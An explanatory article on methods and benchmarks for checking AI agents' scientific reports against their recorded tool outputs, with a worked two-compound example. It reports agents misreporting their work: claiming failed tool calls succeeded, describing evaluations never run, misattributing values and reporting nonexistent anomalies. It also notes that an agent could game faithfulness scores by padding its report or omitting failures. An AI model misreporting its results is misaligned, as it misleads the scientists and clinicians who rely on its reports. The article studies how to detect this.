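# Checking agent-written scientific claims against executed tool outputs

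## What does it mean to check a report against tool outputs?

Many scientific AI systems work by running other programs. A language model requests a simulation, a database search or a prediction, a computer runs it, and the model writes up the results. Checking the write-up against tool outputs means finding out whether the recorded results support each statement in it. Researchers had already studied a similar problem in chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, where the concern is whether the documents support the answer. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) treats the two problems as the same in structure, except that an agent's records are more awkward to check against. A chatbot's sources are a few passages that people wrote for other people, while an agent may leave thousands of machine-written entries, many of them holding the same number for different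 quantities.

### From tool call to report

An agent is a language model that calls tools over several steps and then writes an answer or report. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the process into five steps. An application, which is ordinary software outside the model, sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run one of those tools with particular inputs. The application runs the code and sends the tool output back to the model, which then either makes more tool calls or writes its final text. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls a weather function with Paris as the input, the function returns a temperature of 25 and the unit C, and the model writes a sentence giving 25C. The output carries the identifier of the call that produced it, so anyone with the log can match each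 result to its request.

The trace is the ordered record of all this. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably for the complete record of one attempt at a task, including tool calls, intermediate results and the model's reasoning.

The application produces the tool output, and the model then writes the report with that output in its context. Nothing automatically copies the 25 from the function's output into the sentence about Paris, so the model could write 23 instead.

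Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, formalize how an agent produces an answer from data. At step *i* the agent issues code or a tool call *u*ᵢ, the computer executes it on the data *E*, and the agent receives an observation *o*ᵢ = Exec(*u*ᵢ, *E*). After *n* steps the trace is τ = (*u*₁, *o*₁, …, *u*ₙ, *o*ₙ), and the final answer is *a* = π_θ(*x*, τ), where *x* is the task and π_θ is the agent with model parameters θ. The data can affect the answer only through the observations, but what the model learned in training, stored in θ, also affects it. A sentence in the report may come from either source, and the text alone doesn't show which.

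Zhang and Li asked an agent which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, after deleting that gene, PECAM1, from the dataset. The agent remarked that PECAM1 was missing from the gene list, then chose it as "the only option left". The answer is biologically correct and received full marks on the benchmark, but it did not come from the data. On 18 such questions, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models scored 95% with the data and 83% without any. When Zhang and Li credited a correct answer only if the agent also reacted when they removed the evidence and followed the evidence when they reversed it, the score fell to 41%.

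Long projects leave more room for the text to drift from the work it reports. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes research agents as planning, executing and then synthesizing, with the writing done in a separate stage from whatever logs, plots and outputs have accumulated. It recounts a case from The AI Scientist, a system that produces whole papers. The plan called for cross-validation, which tests a model on successive slices of the data, and for repeating it with several different numbers of slices. Later revisions of the code in effect tested only one number, but the write-up still described the broader evaluation. Ordinary logs do little to expose such mismatches because they record which code ran without linking claims in the text to their evidence.

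An agent can also contradict numbers it has just tabulated. *Position* (2026) describes a particle-physics run in which the agent rejected a false assumption that the experimenters had planted. The agent then chose a quantity to measure and defended the choice with three claims that its own tables refute.

### How scientific agents treat their evidence

A false claim about a scientific result can easily spread because most readers of a report never open the logs. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García et al., 2026) examines how agents handle results as they work. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains, with tasks ranging from identifying unknown metal ions in a simulated laboratory to operating a real atomic force microscope. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind current models.

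For a sample of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the trace into a graph by labelling each message as, for example, a hypothesis, test, evidence or judgment, and drawing arrows between them, such as from a hypothesis to the test that addressed it. Faults show up as missing arrows. The agent ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence in only 26%. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* also reports that agents made claims without supporting evidence in 53% of 619 annotated tasks, a finding that bears more directly on reports.

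That wording is looser than the measurement. The 53% is the share of traces with at least one "untested claim", the study's term for a hypothesis that the agent never linked to a test. A report checker looks for something closer to the study's "unsupported judgment", an interpretation with no evidence behind it. This was much less common, appearing in 9% of traces for GPT-4o, 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for GPT-OSS-120B. Both categories describe what agents wrote while they were working, and one instance is enough to count a trace, so these percentages are not error rates for sentences in finished reports. A language model assigned the labels, though experts who reviewed them on 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of them.

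For finished text and newer models there is *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote fifteen research papers. A language-model judge flagged papers whose reported numbers contradict the evidence. The count ran from 0 of 15 for one agent to 14 of 15 for others, and six of the nine agents had 11 or more. The problem has clearly outlived the older models, although it now depends a great deal on which agent did the writing. (The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine contestants, so the ranking deserves some caution.)

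### Did it run, does the report agree, is it sound?

People who say that they have "verified" an agent's report may mean any of three things.

Checking a report against tool outputs may mean checking that the tool really ran. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but what matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) presents software for catching cases where the call returns an error, times out, fails a format check or never happens, and the model still writes in the first person that the action succeeded. A reviewer can usually settle this by checking the log, provided that software outside the model keeps it.

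People who say a claim has been checked may mean that the result is scientifically sound. Comparing a report with its recorded tool outputs won't reveal that a predictor is useless for the kind of molecule being studied, or that an experiment lacks a control. Alfaqeeh and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their checker for numbers in AI-written papers. When it certifies a number, the recorded files support that number, but the experiment behind it may still be bad.

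Or they may mean that the report agrees with what the tools returned, which is what the checkers discussed here are meant to test. A claim that passes is called grounded. The usual test is entailment, meaning that the claim must be true if the outputs are. A grounded claim can still be false, for example when it accurately copies a wrong prediction, and a true claim can be ungrounded, as the PECAM1 answer was.

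Whether a tool output supports a claim is also a separate question from whether it caused the agent to make that claim. In their survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use two terms to separate these. Execution provenance is the full structured record of a run, including what led to what. Evidence tracing is the view of that record that shows what supports or contradicts each claim. They point out that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. This distinction makes checking easier in one respect, because the checker only has to determine whether something in the record supports a sentence, not why the model wrote it.

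### An invented example: two compounds

In this invented example, an agent has to compare two candidate drug molecules, compound A and compound B, and calls three prediction programs.

The binding predictor returns an IC50 of 250 nM (nanomolar, or billionths of a mole per litre) for A and 40 nM for B. The IC50 is the concentration at which a compound blocks half of its target's activity, so a lower value means a more potent compound. The solubility predictor returns a log S of −3.2 for A and −4.7 for B. Log S is the base-10 logarithm of solubility in moles per litre, which makes A about 32 times as soluble as B. The toxicity predictor times out and returns no value. The agent then writes a report with six claims.

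| No. | Claim in the report | Kind | Basis in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B's IC50 is 40 nM | Direct | The binding predictor returned 40 nM for B |
| 2 | B is about six times as potent as A | Derived | 250 / 40 = 6.25 |
| 3 | B's pIC50 is 7.4 | Transformed | −log₁₀(40 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 7.40 |
| 4 | A's log S is −4.7 | Misattributed | −4.7 is B's value; A's is −3.2 |
| 5 | Both compounds are non-toxic | Without a source | The toxicity predictor timed out |
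| 6 | B is the better candidate | Interpretation | No output settles it |

Only B's IC50 repeats a value the predictor returned for the right compound. The potency ratio and the pIC50 don't appear in any output, but both are fully grounded because they follow from the predictor's numbers by arithmetic. To confirm the ratio, a checker has to find both IC50s, divide them in the right order, and accept "about six" for 6.25. Confirming the pIC50 takes only one IC50, because it is the same prediction on a logarithmic scale.

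The error in the claim about A's solubility is worse than it looks. The −4.7 is a real output from the right tool, copied correctly, but it belongs to the other compound. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most of the unsupported numbers in their hand-labelled sample were also real values from the wrong source. Here the mistake hides A's only advantage, its solubility.

The agent's claim about toxicity is ungrounded, even though both compounds may well be harmless. The trace includes the toxicity call, but the call timed out and so provides no evidence about toxicity. If the agent had written that the toxicity prediction failed, that statement would have been grounded.

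Recommending B as the better candidate is a judgment. It depends on how to weigh potency against solubility and on a toxicity result that nobody has, so two chemists could look at the same outputs and disagree. A checker can still test the facts behind the recommendation, and here it would find one wrong and another missing.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

Checkers also make mistakes, and we can measure those mistakes with the same example. Excluding the recommendation, it contains five claims. The outputs support three of them (B's IC50, the potency ratio and the pIC50) but not the other two (A's log S and the absence of toxicity).

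A crude checker might accept a claim only if its number appears, digit for digit, somewhere in the outputs. It would accept B's IC50 because the outputs contain a 40, and A's log S because they contain a −4.7. It would flag the other three claims.

If *supported* is the positive verdict, precision is the share of a checker's positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of supported claims that it finds. The crude checker marked two claims as supported and was right about one, so its precision is 1/2. It found one of the three supported claims, so its recall is 1/3. A false alarm is a supported claim that the checker flags. The crude checker raised two, on the ratio and the pIC50, which is 2/3 of the supported claims.

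If "positive" instead means *unsupported*, the precision and recall scores swap, even though the five verdicts are the same. Only one of the checker's three flags, the one on toxicity, was right, so precision is 1/3. The checker found one of the two unsupported claims, so recall is 1/2.

Precision and recall are each easy to inflate alone. If "positive" means supported, a checker that accepted only B's IC50 would have perfect precision but a recall of 1/3, while one that accepted all five claims would have perfect recall but a precision of 3/5.

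Published studies differ in which outcome they count as positive. Alfaqeeh and colleagues count a traceable number as positive, so high precision in their paper means a reader can rely on a pass. *Epistemic Guard* counts a hazard as positive. Its software caught 96.15% of hazards but also flagged 38.24% of harmless statements, which is its false-positive rate. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' paper, a false positive is instead an untraceable number that passed the check.

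## How do the checks built for retrieval-augmented generation work?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection for passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to a language model's prompt. The model then answers from those passages, so it can cover recent or obscure facts it did not learn in training.

The model can also add details that appear in none of the passages, and between 2021 and 2024 researchers built tools to catch this. Most of these tools split the answer into claims, find the evidence relevant to each, judge whether that evidence supports the claim, and combine the verdicts into a score. For the report on compounds A and B, such a tool would list the six claims, check each against the matching predictor outputs, and report the share that passed, for example half.

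### Splitting the report into claims

Suppose the agent had put three of its claims in one sentence: "B has an IC50 of 40 nM and is about six times as potent as A, whose log S is −4.7." Only the log S is wrong. A checker that gives one verdict per sentence has to either reject two correct claims or accept a false one.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, dealt with this by breaking text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each convey one piece of information. In biographies written by ChatGPT they counted 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. They score a text *y* against a knowledge source *C* as

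*f*(*y*) = (number of atomic facts in *y* that *C* supports) / (number of atomic facts in *y*).

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. When people checked the facts against Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which has a search engine, scored 71.5%. The definition is easy to apply to agents because it depends only on whether a chosen source supports each fact, and that source can be the agent's trace instead of Wikipedia.

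Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a commercial service that treats each sentence as a single claim and rejects it unless all of it is right. In the documentation's example, the service rejects "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", although Winslet did star in *Titanic*. This rule is safe, but it doesn't show which part of a rejected sentence is wrong.

Splitting sentences into separate facts doesn't reliably make the verdicts more accurate, either. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested this by splitting each sentence into its two to four facts and passing the sentence only if every fact passed. GPT-4's accuracy went from 75.3% to 75.6%, some smaller checkers improved slightly and others got worse, and the cost rose two to four times. The better reason to split sentences in a scientific report is to find which number is wrong.

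A language model usually does the splitting, and it can change a claim in the process. Here are four ways this could happen, using variations on the two-compound report.

| What gets lost | Sentence in the report | Claim after splitting | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | B's IC50 is 40 µM | B's IC50 is 40 | A thousandfold error passes, because the predictor returned 40 (in nM) |
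| Condition | At pH 2, A's log S is −3.2 | A's log S is −3.2 | An error passes, if the predictor assumed pH 7 |
| Comparison | B is about six times as potent as A | B is about six times as potent | A true claim fails, because it no longer has a reference point |
| Subject | A's log S is −4.7 | The log S is −4.7 | A misattributed value passes, because −4.7 is in the outputs |

In three of the four cases, the checker approves a false statement even if it judges the shortened claim perfectly. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) deliberately creates similar distortions to train a checker. For example, it shortens "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue" and turns a forecast of growth into actual growth. Turning forecasts into facts matters for any agent that uses predictors, since "B's predicted IC50" can easily become "B's IC50".

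*ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026), a checker for agents that draw on several tools, offers a partial remedy. Its splitter has to preserve numbers, units, dates and identifiers exactly, along with any source that the answer names. This should keep the unit and the pH, but not necessarily "as A", which is neither a number nor a unit.

### Pairing claims with evidence

The checker then has to find the evidence relevant to each claim. Some early checkers used an entailment model to compare every claim with every piece of evidence. Such a model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

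*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) found that these models do badly when the premise is a whole document. In one example, the model was given an entire document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support in it, and put the probability of entailment at 0.91. *SummaC* instead scores every summary sentence against every document sentence and keeps the highest score for each summary sentence. In the example, those scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, with the lowest going to the unsupported sentence.

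AlignScore (2023) does much the same with larger pieces of evidence. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or parts of words), scores each sentence of the answer against each chunk, and keeps the best score. Its model was trained on seven kinds of language task, including question answering, paraphrase and fact verification.

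The size of the pieces matters for the two compounds. If each predictor output becomes one sentence, the claim "B's IC50 is 40 nM" clearly matches one of them. But neither IC50 alone entails "B is about six times as potent as A", so a sentence-by-sentence checker should flag that claim. A 350-token chunk could hold both IC50s, although the model would still have to divide one by the other.

Keeping only the best score also makes misattributed values more likely to pass. The claim that A's log S is −4.7 closely resembles two lines of evidence, "A's log S is −3.2" and "B's log S is −4.7". A mistakenly high score for either line is enough to pass the claim, and a screen of a thousand compounds would offer far more chances for such a mistake. Laban and colleagues noticed that their method was sensitive to extreme scores and built a second version, which learns to use the whole distribution of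 scores for each sentence.

### Judging support

A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. In *Ragas*, Es, James and colleagues (2023) prompt GPT-3.5 first to turn each sentence of an answer into one or more statements. They then give it the retrieved passages and the list of statements, and prompt it for a short explanation and a yes or no on each statement. A current model can divide 250 by 40 or take a logarithm, so among these methods a language-model judge has the best chance of correctly passing the potency ratio and the pIC50.

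This is expensive because a single answer may contain dozens of claims. *MiniCheck* introduced a much smaller model, with 770 million parameters, trained on artificial examples. GPT-3.5 first splits a human-written claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together, then works all the sentences into a document. Leaving out one of these sentences produces a document that no longer supports the claim. Training on both kinds of document teaches the small model to check every fact in a claim and to combine evidence from different sentences. Checking the potency ratio requires combining evidence in this way, but it also requires arithmetic, which the training examples aren't designed to teach.

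The paper also assembled LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled datasets for testing checkers. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing gets 50%. The simpler version of SummaC scored 67.9%, AlignScore 70.4%, MiniCheck 74.7% and GPT-4 75.3%. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with MiniCheck.

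Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, released another small checker in November 2023, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). It reads a premise and a hypothesis and returns a score between 0 and 1. Vectara's platform now returns such a score with every query. Vectara argues that language-model judges are slow, expensive and often inaccurate. It has a commercial interest in that view, but speed is a real advantage if every answer needs a check. One of the test pairs on the model card is "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" and "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg". The sentences use the same words but swap who admires whom, so counting shared words won't detect the difference. An agent makes the same kind of error if it writes "A is more potent than B" when the tool output shows the reverse.

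### Turning verdicts into a score

The RAGAS faithfulness score is *F* = |*V*| / |*S*|, where *S* is the set of statements in the answer and *V* is the set that the judge found to be supported. For the six claims about A and B, a perfect judge would accept B's IC50, the potency ratio and the pIC50. It would reject the other three, which gives *F* = 3/6 = 0.5. (The recommendation lowers the score even though it is a judgment and not a misreported result.)

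A weaker judge might reject the pIC50 because it can't compute the logarithm, but accept −4.7 for A because that number appears somewhere in the outputs. *F* would still be 3/6, even though two of the six verdicts would be wrong.

A checker can estimate average accuracy well and still judge individual claims poorly, as Min and colleagues' results show. The best automatic versions of FActScore came within two percentage points of the human scores. However, human annotators found 42.5% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies supported, so labelling every fact at random would give 50% and miss by only 7.5 points. One checker that looked up Wikipedia passages and consulted a small language model gave 56.6%, which was further off than random labelling. ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so they added up instead of cancelling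 out. Someone about to synthesize a compound needs a checker that is reliable on individual claims.

An average can also hide an error that the checker has found. Suppose the agent adds 94 true but trivial statements to its report, such as the names of the programs it ran. *F* rises from 0.5 to 0.97, although the claim about A's solubility is still wrong. SummaC has the same problem because it averages its sentence scores. The summary with the unsupported sentence scores 0.67, but with 49 good sentences at 0.99 instead of two, it would score 0.97. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score gives every fact equal weight and doesn't penalize omissions, so an agent could improve its score by deleting any mention of the failed toxicity prediction.

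False alarms accumulate under the obvious alternative, which is to fail a report if any claim in it fails. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, independently of one another, a report with 50 claims, all supported, will pass only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). Some later auditors give important claims more weight. The simplest solution is to print the flagged claims next to the score, which all the claim-by-claim methods can do.

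The original evidence for RAGAS also concerns whole answers. Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages and had ChatGPT answer a question about each, once with the relevant text and once without. RAGAS agreed with human annotators on which answer was more faithful 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10. Telling a sourced answer from an unsourced one is much easier than finding one wrong number in an otherwise accurate report. *ragR* (2026) rebuilt the method for the programming language R and compared it with two human annotators. It found general agreement, but larger discrepancies in identifying unsupported statements.

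### Scoring citations

If an answer cites its sources, a checker can test the citations as well. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called ALCE with two measures for this, citation recall and citation precision. Both measure the quality of the citations in an answer, not of a checker's verdicts.

ALCE scores citations using an entailment model φ, where φ(*P*, *s*) is 1 if the text *P* entails the statement *s* and 0 otherwise. Let *C* be the set of passages that *s* cites. Citation recall for *s* is 1 if *C* is not empty and its passages, joined together, entail *s* (φ(*C*, *s*) = 1). Otherwise it is 0. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it doesn't support *s* alone (φ(*c*, *s*) = 0) but the other citations together do (φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1). Citation precision is 1 for a citation if the statement's recall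 is 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. ALCE averages recall over statements and precision over citations.

Suppose the agent supports its potency ratio by citing the binding outputs for A and B and the solubility output for B. If the entailment model can do the division, the three outputs together entail the ratio, so recall is 1. The solubility output is irrelevant because the two binding outputs entail the ratio without it. Neither binding output entails the ratio alone, but if either is removed, the remaining outputs no longer entail it, so both count as relevant and precision is 2/3.

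If the agent cites only B's binding output, recall is 0, and precision is also 0 even though the citation is half of the evidence needed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support. In *Wyvern*, a system that writes technical reports from web sources, Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these cases by scoring atomic claims instead of sentences. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) also scores smaller claims, and extends the approach to images, audio and video. Splitting sentences into claims can't help with the potency ratio, which is already a single claim and still needs two outputs to support it.

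A check like this is necessary because the presence of a citation is little evidence that a sentence is supported. Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

### Accuracy on text benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Two recent comparisons show how well the best checkers now do on ordinary text. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models and a later 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Bai and colleagues used six benchmarks. Both report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "supported" and "unsupported", where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

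| Checker | Kind | Seo and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, with worked examples in the prompt | General language model | 88.7 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | General language model | not tested | 85.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General language model | 86.0 | 83.7 |
| InFi-Checker (Qwen version) | Small trained checker | not tested | 83.7 |
| ClearCheck | Small trained checker | 83.8 | 79.4 |
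| MiniCheck | Small trained checker | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| AlignScore | Small trained checker | not tested | 80.5 |

The gap between general models and small checkers is only a few points. Neither study includes the newest language models, so the gap has probably widened since.

The benchmarks used to test these checkers are not fully reliable. Seo and colleagues found that 6.7% of the examples had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of the nine checkers they ranked. About a tenth of the ambiguous cases were numerical, such as a claim that gives 1000 when the document gives 1000.3.

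Results on harder material are less reassuring. One of the 14 benchmarks, CoverBench, includes financial tables and data in JSON, a common format for program outputs. On that part, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1, a gap of about 16 points, compared with about three on the main set of ordinary text. ClearCheck, which Seo and colleagues trained on claims that require several steps of reasoning, scored 66.0. Length and complexity also seem to reduce accuracy. *DeepFact* (2026) tested checkers on claims from long research reports written by AI. Its own checker was 83.4% accurate, while the best traditional fact-checker was 24.9 points lower, at 58.5%.

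Most checkers also can't show what kind of error they have found. Bai and colleagues planted six types of error in texts, including swapped names and reversed cause and effect, and tested whether models could identify the type. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 49%, and it correctly labelled only 41% of the texts that had no error. Their InFi-Checker reached 92%, though it had been trained on errors produced by the same process.

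### When the evidence is a tool output

Most of these methods are designed for evidence written in sentences. A predictor is more likely to return a record such as {"id": "B", "ic50": 40, "unit": "nM"}, or a table with the compound in the row label, the quantity in the column heading and the unit in a footnote. If the checker splits that table into chunks, a cell can lose the heading needed to interpret it. An entailment model may also return "neutral" for a record that clearly supports the claim, because the record's format differs from its training data.

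Alvarez and colleagues, who also ran four of the older checkers on traces from medical agents, handle this with two rules. Their checker accepts a claim with a neutral verdict if the evidence is an exact structured record that contains all the claim's literal values and enough of its other words. It overrules an "entailed" verdict if any of the claim's values is missing from the selected output. The second rule is a good defence against invented numbers, but it would probably also reject the pIC50 of 7.4, which is correct but appears in no output.

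Tool outputs can also be too long to check in one pass. Alvarez and colleagues' entailment model takes at most 512 tokens at once, including the claim, and an earlier version took only 256. Google's service accepts up to 200 pieces of evidence of 10,000 characters each, and its documentation advises breaking large pieces into smaller ones. A log of every time step in a simulation can easily exceed the entailment model's limit and may exceed Google's. The checker then compares the claim with only an excerpt, and it will flag a true claim if the excerpt omits the line that supports it.

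Repeated values make it harder to choose that excerpt. In a RAG answer about a film, few sentences in the sources resemble each other closely. In a table of predicted solubilities they all do, and a search by similarity of wording has little to separate A's row from B's. Alvarez and colleagues therefore store each output as a separate item labelled with its tool and source, and never merge them into one block of text. Google's service similarly lets users attach labels such as author or title to each piece of evidence, and a scientific agent could attach a compound name and a run number. Labels don't guarantee the right match, though. In one of Google's own examples, the citation for "It was released in 1997" points to a passage about *Titanic* that contains no date except 1912, while the other passage gives the release date. (This may just be a slip in the documentation.)

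Error messages are also evidence. A checker that collects only successful outputs would miss the toxicity predictor's timeout and flag an honest statement that the prediction failed. Unlike a timeout, a toxicity database search that runs properly and finds nothing on B supports the claim "the search found no toxicity records for B", but neither result supports "B is non-toxic".

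## How well do those checks work on tool outputs?

MiniCheck, AlignScore and similar checkers were scored mostly on ordinary prose. Alvarez and colleagues tested four of them, along with their own checker, ProvenanceGuard, on the recorded tool outputs of a medical agent. The agent answers clinicians' questions by searching PubMed, a database of medical papers, and by reading patient records, which were artificial or anonymized for this study. It does both through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software.

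Abstracts and patient records are still closer to prose than a simulator's output is, so the same checkers might do worse on a simulator.

### How ProvenanceGuard checks a claim

Each tool output carries a source identifier, and ProvenanceGuard routes each claim in the answer to the one source most likely to support it.

Routing relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, with similar lists for similar texts. ProvenanceGuard cuts each source *s* into chunks and averages the chunks' embeddings to get *r*ₛ. It sends a claim with embedding *q* to the source with the highest cos(*q*, *r*ₛ), the cosine of the angle between the two.

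An entailment model then compares the claim with up to 1,500 characters from that source. ProvenanceGuard also uses the model's attention weights to estimate how many of the claim's words have a counterpart in the evidence. Finally, it checks that all "protected values" in the claim, such as numbers, doses, dates and identifiers, appear in the evidence.

No single signal is reliable enough, so ProvenanceGuard combines them with a random forest, which averages the votes of 400 small decision trees to estimate the probability that the source supports the claim. The forest was trained on 1,597 labelled claims. ProvenanceGuard blocks any claim with a probability below 0.65, a threshold Alvarez and colleagues chose using separate validation data.

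If a claim passes, ProvenanceGuard compares the source named in the answer with the one the router chose. This comparison distinguishes only families of sources, such as patient records or medical literature, not single tool calls. One failed claim blocks the whole answer.

How well the checks handle compounds A and B depends largely on what counts as a source. In the example trace that Alvarez and colleagues print, each source identifier is the tool's name with a prefix. Under that scheme, both log S values would belong to one source, the solubility predictor. The false claim that A's log S is −4.7 would be attributed to the right tool, whose output would contain −4.7 as B's value. Only the entailment model could still catch the error.

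Giving each call its own identifier would help, because A's own output doesn't contain −4.7. But checking the potency ratio requires the IC50s of both compounds, and the router picks only one source per claim.

### Accuracy on the medical traces

Alvarez and colleagues collected 281 traces and set aside 40 of them, containing 361 claims, for the final test. A small language model labelled these claims using two prompts, and human experts then reviewed every label. The sources supported 222 of the claims but not the other 139.

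In the table below, the positive verdict is "unsupported", so a checker scores well by blocking unsupported claims without blocking supported ones. The counts are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

| Checker | F1 | 95% interval | Unsupported claims blocked (of 139) | Supported claims blocked (of 222) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProvenanceGuard | 0.802 | 0.664–0.900 | 138 | 67 |
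| MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.645–0.882 | 135 | 71 |
| RAGAS | 0.758 | 0.618–0.861 | 124 | 64 |
| AlignScore | 0.662 | 0.498–0.778 | 131 | 126 |
| SummaC | 0.436 | 0.287–0.555 | 61 | 80 |

ProvenanceGuard's recall was 0.993; it missed only one unsupported claim. Its precision was 0.673, so about a third of the claims it blocked were actually supported. These made up 30% of all supported claims. That error rate may be acceptable if a missed error could harm a patient and a person reviews every flag, but it leaves that person with many flags to review.

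Blocking every claim would give an F1 of 0.556 here, which is higher than SummaC's. AlignScore caught most of the errors, but it also blocked more than half of the supported claims.

MiniCheck, on the other hand, did well on these traces. Its balanced accuracy works out to about 83%, compared with 74.7% on the text benchmark LLM-AggreFact. AlignScore scored roughly the same on both, and SummaC fell from 67.9% to 54%, barely above guessing. The two sets of claims differ in many ways, but at least one checker built for text clearly works on tool outputs.

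The intervals are too wide to rank the top three checkers, ProvenanceGuard, MiniCheck and RAGAS. Alvarez and colleagues computed the intervals by redrawing the 40 traces at random 5,000 times and recalculating the scores. They resampled whole traces because claims from the same answer tend to succeed or fail together. When they compared ProvenanceGuard with MiniCheck directly, the difference was not statistically significant (two-sided *p* ≈ 0.26). ProvenanceGuard also had the advantage of training on claims from the same medical agent. The data show little more than that SummaC did worse than the other three.

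These scores also leave out errors in extracting claims, because every checker received claims that Alvarez and colleagues had extracted in advance. They tested ProvenanceGuard's own claim splitter separately, on 59 other questions. It produced 382 claims, while the reference set had 263. The splitter is supposed to preserve protected values, such as numbers and units, but it did so exactly in only 56% of the matching claims that contained them.

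### Sensors, forecasts and empty results

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that are closer to scientific instruments. Its 225 traces come from agents that monitor industrial equipment using sensor data, anomaly detectors and forecasting models. In one trace, a user asks whether a chiller's water flow showed any anomalies in a particular week. One agent downloads the sensor data, and another runs the anomaly detector, which returns an empty result. A third agent, which writes the summary, then tells the user that anomalies were detected.

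Human reviewers found at least one hallucination in 153 of the 224 traces with complete labels. Badave and colleagues use "hallucination" broadly, so the count includes traces with skipped steps or agents acting outside their role, as well as those with unsupported claims.

An entailment model trained to compare each step of a trace with the steps before it had an F1 of 0.563 at the threshold used, lower than the 0.812 it would have scored by flagging every trace. It did rank a faulty trace above a clean one about 69% of the time, which is better than chance.

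A language-model judge did better, with an F1 of 0.855. It caught 141 of the 153 faulty traces, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 clean ones. It was especially poor at noticing references to earlier results or entities that never existed, which it found in only 3 of the 17 traces that had them. The judge's prompt also included the expected answer, which isn't available for a new scientific result.

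Task completion was a much cruder signal but surprisingly informative. When the benchmark's own evaluation marked a task as incomplete, 90% of the traces contained a hallucination, compared with 2.3% when it marked the task as complete. The two judgments overlap, since falsely claiming to have finished counts as a hallucination. A failed or empty tool call is probably the first thing to look for in a log.

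### Right claim, wrong source

Alvarez and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins "According to the patient's chart" and then says that empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, reduced a measure of mortality. A clinical trial in the evidence supports this finding, but the patient's chart doesn't contain it. A checker that pools all the evidence finds the trial and passes the claim. MiniCheck, RAGAS, AlignScore and SummaC all miss this kind of error because they test whether the evidence supports a claim, but not whether the support comes from the source the answer cites.

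The 281 medical traces can't show how often agents make this mistake, because each contains only one family of source. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured it in six agents that write reports from web searches. The researchers checked each cited claim against the documents it cited and, if those didn't support it, against everything else the agent had retrieved. They counted a claim as misattributed if only those other documents supported it, and as fabricated if nothing the agent had retrieved did.

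Between 7% and 21% of claims were misattributed, depending on the agent, and between 10% and 15% were fabricated. Zhan and colleagues chose tasks that provoke errors, so the rates should be lower on ordinary tasks. Misattribution was still about as common as fabrication, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that it was the more common fault among numbers in agent-written papers.

Alvarez and colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard on such errors by writing 50 answers that each credited a fact from a patient's record to the literature, or the reverse. One of their examples cites PubMed for the fact that a particular patient has asthma. ProvenanceGuard blocked all 50 answers and correctly identified the problem in each.

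This shows that comparing sources works when the answer explicitly names the wrong kind of source. The checker caught all 50 of these errors, so its true detection rate for them is probably at least 93%. But the test didn't measure whether it catches subtler errors, such as crediting the wrong patient's chart, where the kind of source is correct. All 50 answers contained a swap, so a checker that objected to every attribution would have scored just as well.

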